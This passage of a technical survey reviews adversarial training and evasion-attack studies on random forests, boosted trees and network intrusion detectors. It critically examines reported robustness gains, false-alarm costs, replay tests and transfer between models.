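| L2 | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.05 |

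The vote is three times as robust under L0 but much weaker under the other measures, the same pattern as in the experiment. Kantchelian and colleagues did not test the cause, but their training examples could not have corrected this kind of weakness because each changed at most 28 pixels. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.02 would be almost invisible, but no training example included such a change.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some data make such a conflict unavoidable. Their setting has two equally common classes, one strong feature and many weak ones. For example:

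- The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time.
- Each of 100 weak features averages +0.2 in the positive class and −0.2 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has the correct sign about 98% of the time.

One attacker can flip the strong feature. Another can shift every feature by up to 0.4, which is enough to reverse the averages of the weak features but not the sign of the strong one. Suppose the first attacker flips the strong feature of positive inputs, and the second raises every weak feature of negative inputs by 0.4. In both groups, the strong feature is then −1 in 95% of cases and the weak features average +0.2. The groups have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The same is true with the classes reversed, so the error rates under the two attacks must average at least 50%, which is no better than giving every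 input the same label.

Tramèr and Boneh state the result for L1 and L-infinity, but the argument also works for L0 because flipping the strong feature changes only one feature. The argument requires attacks on both classes. If only malicious inputs change, a detector can flag an input when either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones looks malicious. It would catch at least about 95% of malicious inputs under either attack alone, but would flag about 7% of benign inputs, compared with 5% for the strong feature alone and 2% for the weak features. An attacker who could make both changes at once would still evade it.

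A reviewer for ICML, which published the 2016 paper, asked whether combining several distances in one objective would avoid the loss of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh later tried a version of this on neural networks by training on the strongest of several attacks for each image. The networks became robust to more than one kind of change, but their error was usually 5–10 percentage points higher than for networks trained against each attack separately. Tree ensembles may behave differently.

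### How strong the evidence is

The loss of robustness under L1, L2 and L-infinity is better established than the gain under L0. For the original trees, the solver found the smallest possible evading changes. For the hardened trees, it had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so the researchers started it from the fast method's solution and reported the best result after an hour. The distances reported for the hardened trees are therefore upper bounds on the smallest evading change.

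If the solver's best evasion changed 20 pixels, for example, another might change only 15. The gain under L0 may therefore be smaller than reported. The support vector machine's L0 results also came from an approximate search, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. Under the other three measures, the upper bounds for the hardened trees were below the exact distances for the original trees, so a better search could only increase the measured loss of robustness.

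Every benchmarked model classified all 100 evaluation images correctly, so these images may be easier than average. The researchers also tuned the models on the test set, because they wanted the best version of each model rather than a fair comparison of accuracy. The reported error rates are therefore probably too low.

The ICML reviewers mainly criticized the experiment for using only MNIST. One suggested that boosted trees were easy to evade because they relied on only a few pixels, and that the results might differ on a dataset with fewer, more evenly weighted features. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether the method would work on every dataset.

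The researchers chose MNIST partly because its pixels can vary independently. For network flows, a developer would have to make the fast search update derived features and respect the limits on what an attacker can change.

### Repeating the attack for random forests

A random forest has no boosting rounds, because its trees train independently. The closest equivalent is to train a complete forest, attack it, add the altered examples to the training data and train a new forest. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) describes a loop of this kind that works with any learning algorithm. The loop keeps every altered example and stops when the attack produces no new ones.

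In the byte example from the previous section, two of the four malicious flows could still evade the tree after one round of adding copies just past the threshold. The table continues the loop with the same malicious flows (105, 110, 120 and 130 bytes, while benign flows have at least 200) and up to 64 bytes of padding.

| Round | Threshold | Smallest evading size | Flows that can reach it | Threshold after retraining |
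|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 166 | 4 | 183 |
| 2 | 183 | 184 | 2 | 192 |
| 3 | 192 | 193 | 1 | 196.5 |
| 4 | 196.5 | 197 | 0 | no change |

Three rounds stop all four flows without any false alarms on the training data.

Adversarial boosting can discard its old copies because the trees that learned from them remain in the ensemble, but a developer who retrains the model has to keep them. In the earlier bytes-and-duration example, a tree retrained on padded copies splits on duration, and the attacker responds by making the flows longer. If the developer then discards the padded copies, the next tree can return to bytes, and padding works again. With both sets of copies, the tree has to use both features, so the attacker has to change both.

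Because Li and colleagues keep the copies, they can also guarantee that when the loop stops, the training loss is at least as large as the loss under attack. By then, the training set contains the best attack on each malicious training example, so the training loss includes the loss on all these attacks, plus other terms that cannot be negative. Removing copies, or giving them less weight to restore the original class balance, breaks this guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the search always finds the attacker's best move. It covers only the training examples, so a forest of deep trees could fit every copy and still miss altered versions of new malware.

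Li and colleagues tested the loop on spam and handwritten digits. It usually finished in 5 to 20 rounds and did not significantly reduce performance on unaltered data. Their models included logistic regression and neural networks, but no tree ensembles.

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, tested repeated retraining on a random forest. The forest used the features of MaMaDroid, an Android malware detector that analyses how the parts of an app call each other. The attacks changed the pattern of calls by moving code within the app and updating the references to it. In each round, the researchers altered 40 malicious apps and added them to a training set of about 64,000 apps. They then tested the forest on altered versions of 100 other malicious apps.

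| Attack | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on the same attack | Detected after retraining on altered feature vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves code at random | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Moves code using statistics from sample apps | 0% | 96% | 0% |

On unaltered apps, the area under the ROC curve stayed above 90%, about the same as before. The improvement is large for so few added apps, but Berger and colleagues did not compare it with the result of a single round, so it is unclear how much of it came from repetition. The attacks that moved code did not use the forest's predictions, so each round added more altered apps without targeting the retrained forest's remaining weaknesses.

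One of the two attacks on feature vectors used the forest's scores, but retraining on its output left detection at 0%. Repeating an attack on the current model does not help if the altered vectors look nothing like the apps a real attacker would produce.

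## Results on network intrusion detectors

Most experiments on network intrusion detectors use one-off augmentation, and all the studies below found that it improved detection of altered attacks. They report much less about false alarms. Several give only the share of malicious flows that the model labels correctly, and a model can raise that share just by flagging more traffic of every kind.

### Retraining the botnet detectors

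Apruzzese and colleagues trained one random forest for each botnet family, with 20 benign flows for every malicious one. They used 80% of each family's flows for training and altered the other 20% to make the adversarial test sets. To harden the forests, they added 10% of these altered flows to the training data and retrained them.

| | Recall on unaltered flows | Recall on altered flows |
|---|---|---|
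| Original forests | 0.9684 | 0.2573 |
| Retrained forests | 0.9695 | 0.4987 |

The researchers then tested the retrained forests on the same altered datasets that the 10% came from, so some test flows were also training examples. If the forests detected all of those flows, their recall on the other 90% was only about 44%.

Even the other 90% closely resembled flows in the training sample. The generator makes 135 altered versions of each test flow, so a random 10% sample would include 13 or 14 versions of a typical flow. A forest could have trained on a flow with 128 extra bytes and then been tested on the same flow with 64 or 256. The improvement could be smaller on botnet traffic that the forest had not trained on in any version.

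Half of the altered flows evaded the retrained forests despite these favourable conditions, possibly because many altered flows look like benign ones in all 20 features. If so, no number of copies would help. The original forests' recall ranged from 45% down to 11% depending on the size of the increases. The paper doesn't break down the retrained forests' recall in this way, so we can't tell whether retraining helped more against small alterations or large ones.

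The effect on false alarms is also unknown, but they may have increased. If the 10% came from all 135 versions, the altered flows outnumbered the original malicious training flows by more than three to one. Unless the researchers also added benign flows, the ratio of benign to malicious training examples then fell from 20:1 to less than 5:1, which would normally make a forest flag more traffic.

### High accuracy on malicious flows

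In the 2022 study that introduced A2PM, the generator that learns its limits from the data, Vitorino and colleagues used about 1.14 million flows from two days of CICIDS2017 traffic, covering one benign class and seven attack classes. They fitted the generator to the training data only and used it to make one altered copy of each malicious training flow. Then they attacked the held-out malicious flows for up to 50 rounds.

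Before augmentation, the random forest correctly labelled more than 99% of the unaltered malicious flows. After 50 rounds of a targeted attack, which tries to get malicious flows labelled benign, it labelled very few correctly. The augmented forest correctly labelled 99.91% of the unaltered flows, making about 70 errors on the test set's roughly 80,000 malicious flows, and kept that score throughout the attack.

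Extra weight on the malicious classes from the added copies probably doesn't explain this result. The forests used balanced class weights, which give every class the same total weight regardless of its size, so the copies left the totals unchanged. But balanced weights give the seven attack classes seven eighths of the weight and the benign class one eighth, which encourages a forest to flag doubtful traffic. The accuracy figures leave out benign flows, so they don't show how often the forests flagged them.

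On IoT-23, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, the original forest was already fairly robust. Its accuracy on malicious flows levelled off at about 86% under the targeted attack, and augmentation kept it above 99%. In the untargeted test, the attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, such as "port scan" for a denial-of-service flow. The augmented forest made fewer errors there, but Vitorino and colleagues found no considerable improvement. The smaller benefit matters less for detection alone, since a malicious flow with the wrong attack label still raises an alarm.

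In a 2023 follow-up, Vitorino and colleagues tested more models: a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and an isolation forest, which looks for unusual inputs instead of learning from labels. They again added one altered copy per malicious flow, and allowed the attack 30 attempts.

When classifying traffic only as malicious or benign, all four models detected more than 99% of unaltered malicious flows on IoT-23. Under attack, XGBoost had the lowest detection rate, at 68.35%. On Bot-IoT, LightGBM's rate fell to 26.04% under attack. After augmentation, the random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM all stayed above 97% on Bot-IoT. The isolation forest did worse on that dataset, where it had detected less than 85% of malicious flows even when they were unaltered.

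The 2023 accuracy figures also leave out benign flows, which is a serious gap for Bot-IoT. Only 477 of its 668,522 flows are benign, so the test set had about 143 benign flows. The paper does not report false positive rates for Bot-IoT, and with so few benign flows, a single false alarm would have changed the rate by 0.7 percentage points.

### The cost on unaltered traffic

The 2024 benchmark is more complete because it reports the false positive rate and precision for every model. Vitorino and colleagues tested a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a boosted ensemble in which each feature contributes separately to the score. The models used 24 features, nearly all of which describe timing, such as the gaps between packets. They were trained on 70% of each dataset, plus one altered copy of each malicious flow in that portion. The researchers then attacked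 each model separately, altering the malicious flows in the other 30% for up to 15 rounds.

The table shows the results on CICIDS2017, in percent, before and after augmentation.

| Model | Recall under attack | Clean recall | False positive rate | Clean F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.01 → 74.12 | 88.59 → 74.30 | 2.76 → 0.18 | 89.65 → 84.96 |
| XGBoost | 0.03 → 76.50 | 88.94 → 78.07 | 2.78 → 0.26 | 89.83 → 87.27 |
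| LightGBM | 0.05 → 73.05 | 88.09 → 76.01 | 2.95 → 0.25 | 89.09 → 85.97 |
| EBM | 0.01 → 60.08 | 87.86 → 77.31 | 2.84 → 0.38 | 89.13 → 86.60 |

All four models became far more robust, and all four missed more unaltered attacks. The test set had about 79,950 malicious and 261,630 benign flows, so the random forest's percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Original forest | Augmented forest | Change |
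|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 9,100 | 20,500 | 11,400 more |
| False alarms | 7,220 | 470 | 6,750 fewer |

Vitorino and colleagues conclude that augmentation improved the models' robustness "without their generalization to regular traffic being affected" and without costly increases in false alarms. On this dataset, false alarms fell by more than 90%, but generalization to regular traffic got worse. The augmented forest missed more than twice as many ordinary attacks and made about 4,700 more errors in total.

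That does not necessarily make it the worse detector. About 23% of the flows in this dataset are malicious, a much higher share than in most real networks. Suppose a network carries a million benign flows and 1,000 malicious ones, and the error rates stay the same:

| | Attacks detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forest | 886 | 27,600 | 3% |
| Augmented forest | 743 | 1,800 | 29% |

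Many security teams would accept 143 more missed flows to avoid nearly 26,000 false alarms. But they might get the same benefit without augmentation, by raising the original forest's cut-off so that it flags only the flows it scores as most likely to be attacks.

### Comparing at equal false positive rates

The benchmark compares the two forests at the default cut-off, where they have very different false positive rates. To find how much augmentation really lowers recall, we would need to raise the original forest's cut-off until its false positive rate was also 0.18%, and then compare the two forests' recall. The original forest's recall would fall, but the paper doesn't contain the data to work out how far.

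If the unaugmented forest's score on unaltered traffic fell to 65%, the augmented forest would be better on that traffic, with 74.30%. If it fell only to 85%, augmentation would have lowered the score by almost 11 percentage points. The published figures are compatible with both possibilities.

The improvement in robustness does not depend on this missing comparison. Raising the original forest's cut-off to lower its false positive rate from 2.76% to the augmented forest's 0.18% can only reduce the number of flows it flags. Altered flows that evaded it before would still evade it, so it would detect at most 0.01% of the altered flows, compared with 74.12% for the augmented forest. The augmented forest therefore doesn't look robust only because it flags more traffic.

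Zaro's method of setting every model's cut-off for a 1% false positive rate would allow such a comparison. With cut-offs set on up to 20,000 held-out benign flows, the false positive rates on the benign test flows were within about 0.1 percentage points of the target. For a target as low as 0.18%, the cut-off would depend on the 36 highest-scoring flows out of 20,000, so a larger set would give a more reliable cut-off.

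A cut-off set this way can also become outdated. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of the traffic and tested on the latest 30%, the false positive rate rose to 1.6% for the random forest and 1.4% for XGBoost. Researchers comparing an original model with an augmented one should therefore check that the two models still have equal false positive rates on the test data.

### Corrected traffic and newer traffic

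The benchmark also used HIKARI, a dataset of traffic recorded in 2021, and a corrected version of CICIDS2017 under the name NewCICIDS. The table gives percentages before and after augmentation.

| Dataset | Model | Recall under attack | Clean recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewCICIDS | Random forest | 0.01 → 99.08 | 99.92 → 99.20 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| NewCICIDS | XGBoost | 0.01 → 99.64 | 99.94 → 99.89 | 0.06 → 0.05 |
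| NewCICIDS | LightGBM | 0.03 → 86.10 | 99.79 → 99.54 | 0.20 → 0.19 |
| NewCICIDS | EBM | 0.11 → 95.02 | 99.84 → 99.71 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| HIKARI | Random forest | 0.01 → 69.46 | 71.84 → 71.59 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| HIKARI | XGBoost | 0.17 → 44.72 | 71.91 → 72.01 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| HIKARI | LightGBM | 0.01 → 15.63 | 72.13 → 72.01 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| HIKARI | EBM | 14.86 → 46.14 | 72.01 → 71.94 | 0.01 → 0.01 |

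On NewCICIDS, augmentation did little harm. The random forest lost 0.72 percentage points of clean recall, the other models lost at most 0.25, and false positive rates hardly changed. Such small losses would be expected if the 24 features separate the two classes well. In the uncorrected data, errors in the flows and their labels probably make the classes overlap.

However, the class counts for NewCICIDS do not fit the results. The paper lists 638,432 benign and 106,538 malicious flows, so a model that missed every attack would still be about 86% accurate. The attacked models were only about 64% accurate, which implies that about 36% of the test flows were malicious, rather than 14%. The recall figures may still be correct, but they cannot be reliably converted into numbers of flows.

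On HIKARI, augmentation barely reduced performance on unaltered traffic, but it protected some models much better than others. Of about 4,005 malicious test flows, the augmented random forest still detected about 2,780 under attack, XGBoost about 1,790 and LightGBM about 630. All the models missed about 28% of these flows even when they were unaltered, so the attack made the random forest miss only a few more, while LightGBM missed most of the flows it could normally detect.

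Vitorino and colleagues suggest that the newer attacks are more complex and harder to distinguish from benign traffic. That may explain the low clean recall, but not why the forest did so much better than LightGBM on the same flows. The LightGBM trees had at most 15 leaves, while the forest's trees could be 8 to 16 levels deep, so LightGBM may have lacked the capacity to fit both the original flows and the copies, though nobody has tested this. LightGBM was also the least robust of the augmented models on NewCICIDS.

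### Precision is not the share of attacks detected

Under attack on HIKARI, the original XGBoost model had a recall of 0.17%, which is the share of attacks it detected. The paper interprets the model's precision of 58.33% as more than half of the adversarial examples being detected, but precision doesn't measure that share.

A recall of 0.17% on 4,005 malicious flows is 7 detections. The reported precision and false positive rate are consistent with 5 false alarms among about 64,470 benign flows, since 7/(7 + 5) is 58.33%. The model therefore flagged 12 flows and missed 3,998 attacks. Precision can remain high for any model that almost never flags benign traffic, even if it misses almost every attack.

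The same confusion affects the paper's ranking of the models. The paper describes the random forest and LightGBM as less robust on HIKARI and reports that XGBoost and EBM kept reasonably good precision. Measured by recall, EBM was the only original model that resisted the attack to any useful degree, and after augmentation the random forest was the most robust of the four by more than 20 percentage points.

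### Random alterations in training and testing

In their three studies, Vitorino and colleagues used A2PM to generate both the altered training copies and the test attacks. They fitted it separately to the training data and the test data, which prevents direct leakage. But both sets are random samples of the same traffic, so A2PM learns almost the same ranges from each. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model can recognise more alterations of the kind it trained on.

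A2PM also draws its alterations at random and doesn't search for the worst case. After each round, it retries only the flows that have not yet evaded the model, but it doesn't use the model's scores to choose the next alteration.

Such an attack can easily miss an evasion that needs several features to change together. In the 2022 study, Vitorino and colleagues gave each numerical feature a 60% chance of changing in a round, and the direction is normally random, so a given feature increases in about 30% of rounds. If a flow evades the model only when five particular features all increase, the chance of this in each round is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If every round starts from the original flow, the attack has about an 11% chance of finding the evasion in 50 rounds and less than a 4% chance in 15. A search that examined the trees could find the evasion directly.

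The figures for the augmented models are therefore upper limits on their recall against an attacker who chooses better among the same changes. The original models' recall of 0.01% could hardly fall further. On HIKARI, random alterations hid most of the attacks that LightGBM would otherwise have detected, even after it had trained on similar alterations.

The random division of flows may make the results look even better. Zaro points out that flows from the same attack session have almost identical statistics and can end up on both sides of a random split. When the flows were split by time instead, recall under attack at budgets up to 0.2 fell from 99.8% to 98.5% for Zaro's undefended random forest and from 99.8% to 98.2% for XGBoost. These losses are small, but Zaro's models were already very robust. The benchmark does not run this test on models that depend on augmentation.

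### The effect of the available features

Two of the studies used the same two days of CICIDS2017 traffic and the same generator, but the augmented random forest detected 99.91% of altered flows in the 2022 study and 74.12% in the 2024 study. The choice of features is probably an important reason. The 2022 forest had 83 features, including the port and protocol, which the attack could not change, so it could learn to rely on those two when the timing looked benign. The 2024 forest had no such alternative because it had only 24 features, almost all about timing.

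The wider feature set was not enough without augmentation, since the original 2022 forest also failed under attack. Fixed features help only if the trees use them, and ordinary training doesn't favor them. The studies also differ in other ways, such as tree depth and the use of several attack classes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

The choice of features to alter may also help explain why Zaro's undefended models held up so well on a corrected version of CICIDS2017, while the benchmark's undefended random forest detected only 0.01% of altered flows on a similarly corrected version. Several of the benchmark's 24 features describe the victim's replies, and its attack altered these features, whereas Zaro held them fixed.

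The alterations were probably larger in the benchmark as well. Zaro's attacker could roughly double a typical feature at a budget of 0.2, whereas the size of A2PM's changes depends on the feature's range across the whole attack class. If the gaps between packets in a class ranged from 0 to 120 seconds, A2PM's default settings could add 12 to 36 seconds to a gap of 1 second. Some of the large improvement from augmentation in the benchmark may therefore come from a weak starting point, since the model has few safe features and the attacker can change all its features a great deal.

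### Copies from a graph autoencoder

One study avoided using the same generator for training and testing. In *Hardening Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems with Synthetic NetFlows* (2024), Venturi, Galli and colleagues made their training copies with a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the items in a network of connections and then tries to reconstruct the network. All the models they hardened were random forests.

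The method has four steps:

1. Represent each flow as a point, and connect two points if their flows share a machine.
2. Train the autoencoder to compress each point into a short list of numbers that reflects the flow's features and its connections.
3. Train a small random forest to reconstruct the flow's features from those numbers. The reconstruction is never perfect, and its errors serve as the alterations.
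4. Discard reconstructed flows with impossible values, such as a negative duration or a wrong number of bytes per second.

The reconstructed flows are variations on real attacks and are not designed to evade a detector. The researchers expected some of them to resemble what an attacker might produce.

They used ToN-IoT, a collection of network traffic and device data, and trained a separate forest for each of eight attack types, with 200,000 benign and 10,000 malicious flows. The reconstructed flows doubled the number of malicious examples, so they added real benign flows to keep the ratio of benign to malicious at 20:1. To test the forests, they applied the fixed increases in features such as duration, bytes and packets from earlier work on botnet detectors.

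| Attack type | Recall on altered flows | Clean F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.613 → 0.747 | 1.000 → 0.999 |
| Distributed denial of service | 0.781 → 0.828 | 0.981 → 0.988 |
| Denial of service | 0.465 → 0.917 | 0.995 → 0.997 |
| Injection | 0.887 → 0.972 | 0.991 → 0.996 |
| Password | 0.567 → 0.624 | 0.983 → 0.987 |
| Ransomware | 0.269 → 0.587 | 0.923 → 0.939 |
| Scanning | 0.727 → 0.995 | 0.998 → 0.998 |
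| Cross-site scripting | 0.925 → 0.945 | 0.978 → 0.987 |
| Average | 0.654 → 0.827 | 0.981 → 0.987 |

Recall on altered flows improved for every attack type, by between 2 and 45 percentage points. The forests could not have achieved this by memorising the test's fixed increments, because the training copies came from a different process. A general increase in flagging is also an unlikely explanation, because the class ratio stayed constant.

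The small improvement on unaltered traffic is harder to interpret. It amounts to roughly 25 fewer errors per forest, on test sets that each contain about 2,000 malicious and 40,000 benign flows. The hardened forests also trained on about twice as many benign flows, which alone could have produced this improvement. A forest trained on the additional benign flows and exact duplicates of the malicious ones would have shown whether the reconstructed attacks contributed.

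Test data may also have leaked into training. Venturi and colleagues describe building the graph from each complete dataset, then splitting the augmented data into training and test sets. If they did this, the training data would include reconstructions of test flows, and both sets of results for the hardened forests would be somewhat too favourable.

### Attacks transferred from a neural network

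The largest recent experiment, in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026), covers fifteen detectors, seven of them tree ensembles. It used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several intrusion datasets in a common format. Alatawi ran eight attacks against a neural network and tested all the detectors on the resulting adversarial examples.

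Before hardening, an average of 56% of the examples evaded a detector by passing as normal traffic. The tree ensembles' recall figures imply that about 71% of the examples evaded the random forest, 52% evaded XGBoost and 25% evaded LightGBM. LightGBM was the most robust of the undefended models here, although it was the least robust of the augmented models on HIKARI.

Alatawi then added about 821,000 adversarial examples to a training set with 924,000 ordinary attack flows and 4.1 million benign ones. Unlike in the other studies, the altered flows had their own label, "adversarial", so the models learned three classes. The average evasion rate fell to 25%.

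The improvement depended heavily on the attack. After hardening, only 3% to 5% of the examples from two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, evaded the detectors, compared with 44% for ZOO and 39% for a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. These figures are averages over all fifteen detectors, including linear models and neural networks, so they do not show how much the tree ensembles improved. An ensemble of several hardened LightGBM models had an evasion rate of zero for seven of the attacks and 27% for ZOO.

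The hardened models may partly have learned to recognise the attack software. A second model in the study identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had produced an example, so the alterations leave distinctive traces. The attacks changed the features without checking that real traffic could have the resulting values. An attacker who changed real packets might leave none of these traces, and the detectors might then miss the altered flows.

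The effect of adversarial training on accuracy for unaltered traffic is also unclear. Alatawi reports that average balanced accuracy, the mean of the recall for each class, rose from 0.79 to 0.82. But both figures come from test sets that mix altered and unaltered flows, and the 0.79 covers two classes while the 0.82 covers three. Alatawi gives no separate results for the hardened models on unaltered traffic.

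*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) combined several kinds of model with adversarial training. The combined detector found 87.55% of the attacks in NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset, and 91.24% in UNSW-NB15 when a neural network generated the alterations. The paper compares this detector with single models trained only on original traffic, so the improvement could come from the adversarial examples, combining the models, or both.

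## Attacks that differ from those used in training

An attacker who meets a hardened detector can change tactics. Researchers can test for this in three ways:

- A replay test takes adversarial examples made against the original model and runs them through the retrained one.
- A fresh attack uses the same method as before, but searches for weaknesses in the retrained model.
- A new attack uses a different method from the one that made the training copies, or a larger perturbation budget.

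A detector retrained on adversarial examples can detect all of them and still miss those from a new attack. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) describes a neural network that learns to alter malware until a detector labels it benign. When the researchers retrained the detector on the altered malware, it detected 100% of those examples. They then retrained the neural network against the updated detector, which detected 0% of the new examples. One of the random forests in *Mal-D2GAN* had a similar result, with its detection rate falling from 100% to 0.29%.

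### Why replayed examples flatter a retrained model

A replay test uses examples that fooled the original model, so the original model's recall on them is zero. With only two labels, the retrained model is right whenever its prediction differs from the original's. The retrained model's recall is therefore the share of examples on which the two predictions differ, whatever the reason.

In the earlier byte example, malicious flows have 105 to 130 bytes, benign flows have 200 or more, and the threshold is 165. An attack that adds as little padding as possible brings all four malicious flows to 166 bytes, so they evade the tree. If the defender retrains on newer data without any altered copies, and the smallest benign flow happens to have 206 bytes, the threshold moves to 168. The tree then detects all four of the 166-byte flows when they are replayed, and recall rises from 0% to 100% without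 adversarial training. A new attack that pads the flows to 169 bytes evades the tree again.

If the smallest benign flow had 194 bytes, the threshold would move to 162 and the replayed flows would still evade detection. But recall cannot fall below zero, so accidental differences between the models can only raise it.

A defender can measure this effect by retraining on the original data with a different random seed and replaying the same examples. Only the improvement beyond that control is due to the added copies. Replay tests are still useful for checking whether a detector catches altered malware already in circulation.

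### How well examples transfer between trees

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, measured how well examples made against one decision tree fool others. None of the trees was adversarially trained. For each of six datasets, including two on credit risk and one on reoffending, the researchers listed all the small trees that scored almost as well as the best one, which gave between 100,000 and 1.5 million trees per dataset.

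They then attacked the best tree with the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues and tested the other trees on the resulting examples. Trees whose predictions on unaltered data differed more from the best tree's tended to resist these examples better. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four.

On the other two datasets, some trees that made the same predictions as the best tree on unaltered data still did well on the adversarial examples. Two trees can agree on every real example but place their thresholds at different points in the gaps between examples, so a replay test can show an improvement even if the model's predictions on unaltered data have not changed.

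Hsu and colleagues also give a limit on how much a different model can help. On any set of attacked inputs, two models' error rates can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. If the original model is wrong on 80% of the inputs and the retrained model disagrees with it on 30%, the retrained model is still wrong on at least 50%.

Direct attacks were far more successful than transferred ones. On three of the datasets, the researchers attacked each near-optimal tree separately, changing one yes/no feature per example. Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for every tree except one. The contrast is large, although the attack and the tree sizes differed from those in the transfer test. Most of these trees would look robust if tested only on examples aimed at a sufficiently different tree.

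An attacker who has no copy of the newest model can look for inputs that fool several older ones at once. In a smaller test with up to ten trees, such inputs were more effective across the group than inputs aimed at the best tree alone. They became less effective against each tree as the number of targeted trees grew, because the trees differed in which inputs evaded them.

All these results are for single trees. Two random forests trained on the same data probably differ less in their predictions than two single trees do, because each forest averages many trees. A replay test may therefore overstate the robustness of a forest less than that of a single tree.

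### Training on Square Attack copies

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested retrained tree ensembles on the attack used in training and on two others. Rajhans and Khawarey used Square Attack to make altered copies of training examples, with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations per feature. They added copies equal to 25% of the original training set (about 16,500 for the UNSW-NB15 traffic) and retrained each model once. They then measured the Robustness Index, the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3, under Square Attack, ZOO and HopSkipJump.

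| Dataset | Model | Change in index, Square Attack | Change in index, ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | +0.383 | −0.049 |
| Phishing | Random forest | −0.049 | slightly lower |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | +0.075 | +0.045 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | +0.156 | +0.006 |

The largest improvement was for XGBoost on the phishing data, where its index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, close to the undefended random forest's 0.769. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.001.

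The forest on UNSW-NB15 improved from 0.184 to 0.340 on average over budgets, but it remained weak at the larger ones. Before augmentation, its accuracy on the test examples was close to zero at budgets of 0.167 and above. Afterwards it was 32% at 0.167 and 7% at 0.3, even though the forest had trained on copies altered by up to 0.3.

Adversarial training lowered the forest's clean accuracy by 0.007. The original forest made about 36 errors per thousand records, so errors rose by about a fifth. Rajhans and Khawarey also trained neural networks on altered examples, and these lost 2–4% of clean accuracy while improving the index by 0.08 to 0.12. The trees lost much less accuracy, although the attacks and budgets were different.

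The gains carried over unevenly to the other two attacks. XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 improved under all three, including a rise of 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which the researchers interpret as real hardening of the boundary. The forest on the same data improved mainly under Square Attack. Its index rose by only 0.006 under ZOO and did not change under HopSkipJump, but it had less room to improve there because it started at 0.809 and 0.844, respectively.

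After retraining, XGBoost on the phishing data became slightly easier to evade with ZOO, and its index fell from 0.977 to 0.928. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to a smoother surface, which makes ZOO's gradient estimates more informative. ZOO had barely worked on the original model, so the lower index may partly reflect a more effective attack. But the retrained model also lost a little robustness, since it misclassified more of the inputs ZOO produced while its clean accuracy hardly changed.

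The random forest on the phishing data got worse under the attack it had trained on, with its index falling from 0.769 to 0.720. Its clean accuracy also fell by 0.004, and its indices under ZOO and HopSkipJump fell slightly. The researchers attribute the declines to the large training budget but did not train with a smaller one to check.

The drop may also be partly noise. In the paper's main comparison, the undefended phishing forest has an index of 0.793 under Square Attack, not 0.769. The fall after augmentation is only about twice the difference between these two measurements. With 300 test examples and an accuracy of 77%, the standard error at any one budget is about 2.4 percentage points. It is larger for HopSkipJump, which the researchers ran on 120 examples. The improvement of 0.383 for XGBoost is far too large to be noise, but the smaller changes are less certain.

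No test went above the training budget, so the experiment does not show how the models would perform under larger alterations. The alterations were also not restricted to realistic inputs. The paper describes the 48 phishing features as having two or three possible values. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a budget of 0.3 standard deviations allows a change of at most 0.15. No real web address has a value of 0.15 for such a feature, and an attacker who changed it would have to switch it between 0 and 1.

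### Credit scoring, phishing and malware

Credit scoring offers a more realistic test, because applicants can change only some of what a lender knows about them. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, attacked a random forest that a bank in Luxembourg used to approve or reject overdrafts. The forest had 500 trees and used 46 features, of which an attacker could change 16. The attack looked for changes to those 16 that satisfied the bank's rules, such as the requirement that the debt ratio match the customer's income and repayments.

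The attack started from 4,000 requests that the forest had correctly rejected and got 8.45% of them, about 340, approved. It produced about 13,000 valid adversarial examples, nearly 40 versions of each of these requests. After retraining on such examples, the forest resisted the same attack on a second random sample of 4,000 rejected requests.

This was a fresh attack by the same method with similar settings, so the result is stronger evidence than a replay test would have given. Another method or a longer search might still succeed. A forest can also resist attacks by rejecting more requests of every kind. Bank employees review each rejection, so this would give them more work.

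Some of the same researchers gave the attacker a bigger advantage in a later study, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021). They retrained random forests on examples generated by MoEvA2, a genetic search, then attacked the retrained forests with a budget four times as large as the one used for training. MoEvA2 keeps a population of altered versions of an input, combines and mutates them, and selects those that best fool the model while staying close to the original and satisfying the constraints.

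| Data | Inputs attacked | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 4,000 | 41.51% | 3.90% |
| Phishing addresses | 1,129 | 31.89% | 22.14% |
| Windows malware | 1,308 | 39.30% | 37.69% |
| Botnet traffic | 389 | 5.41% | 4.67% |

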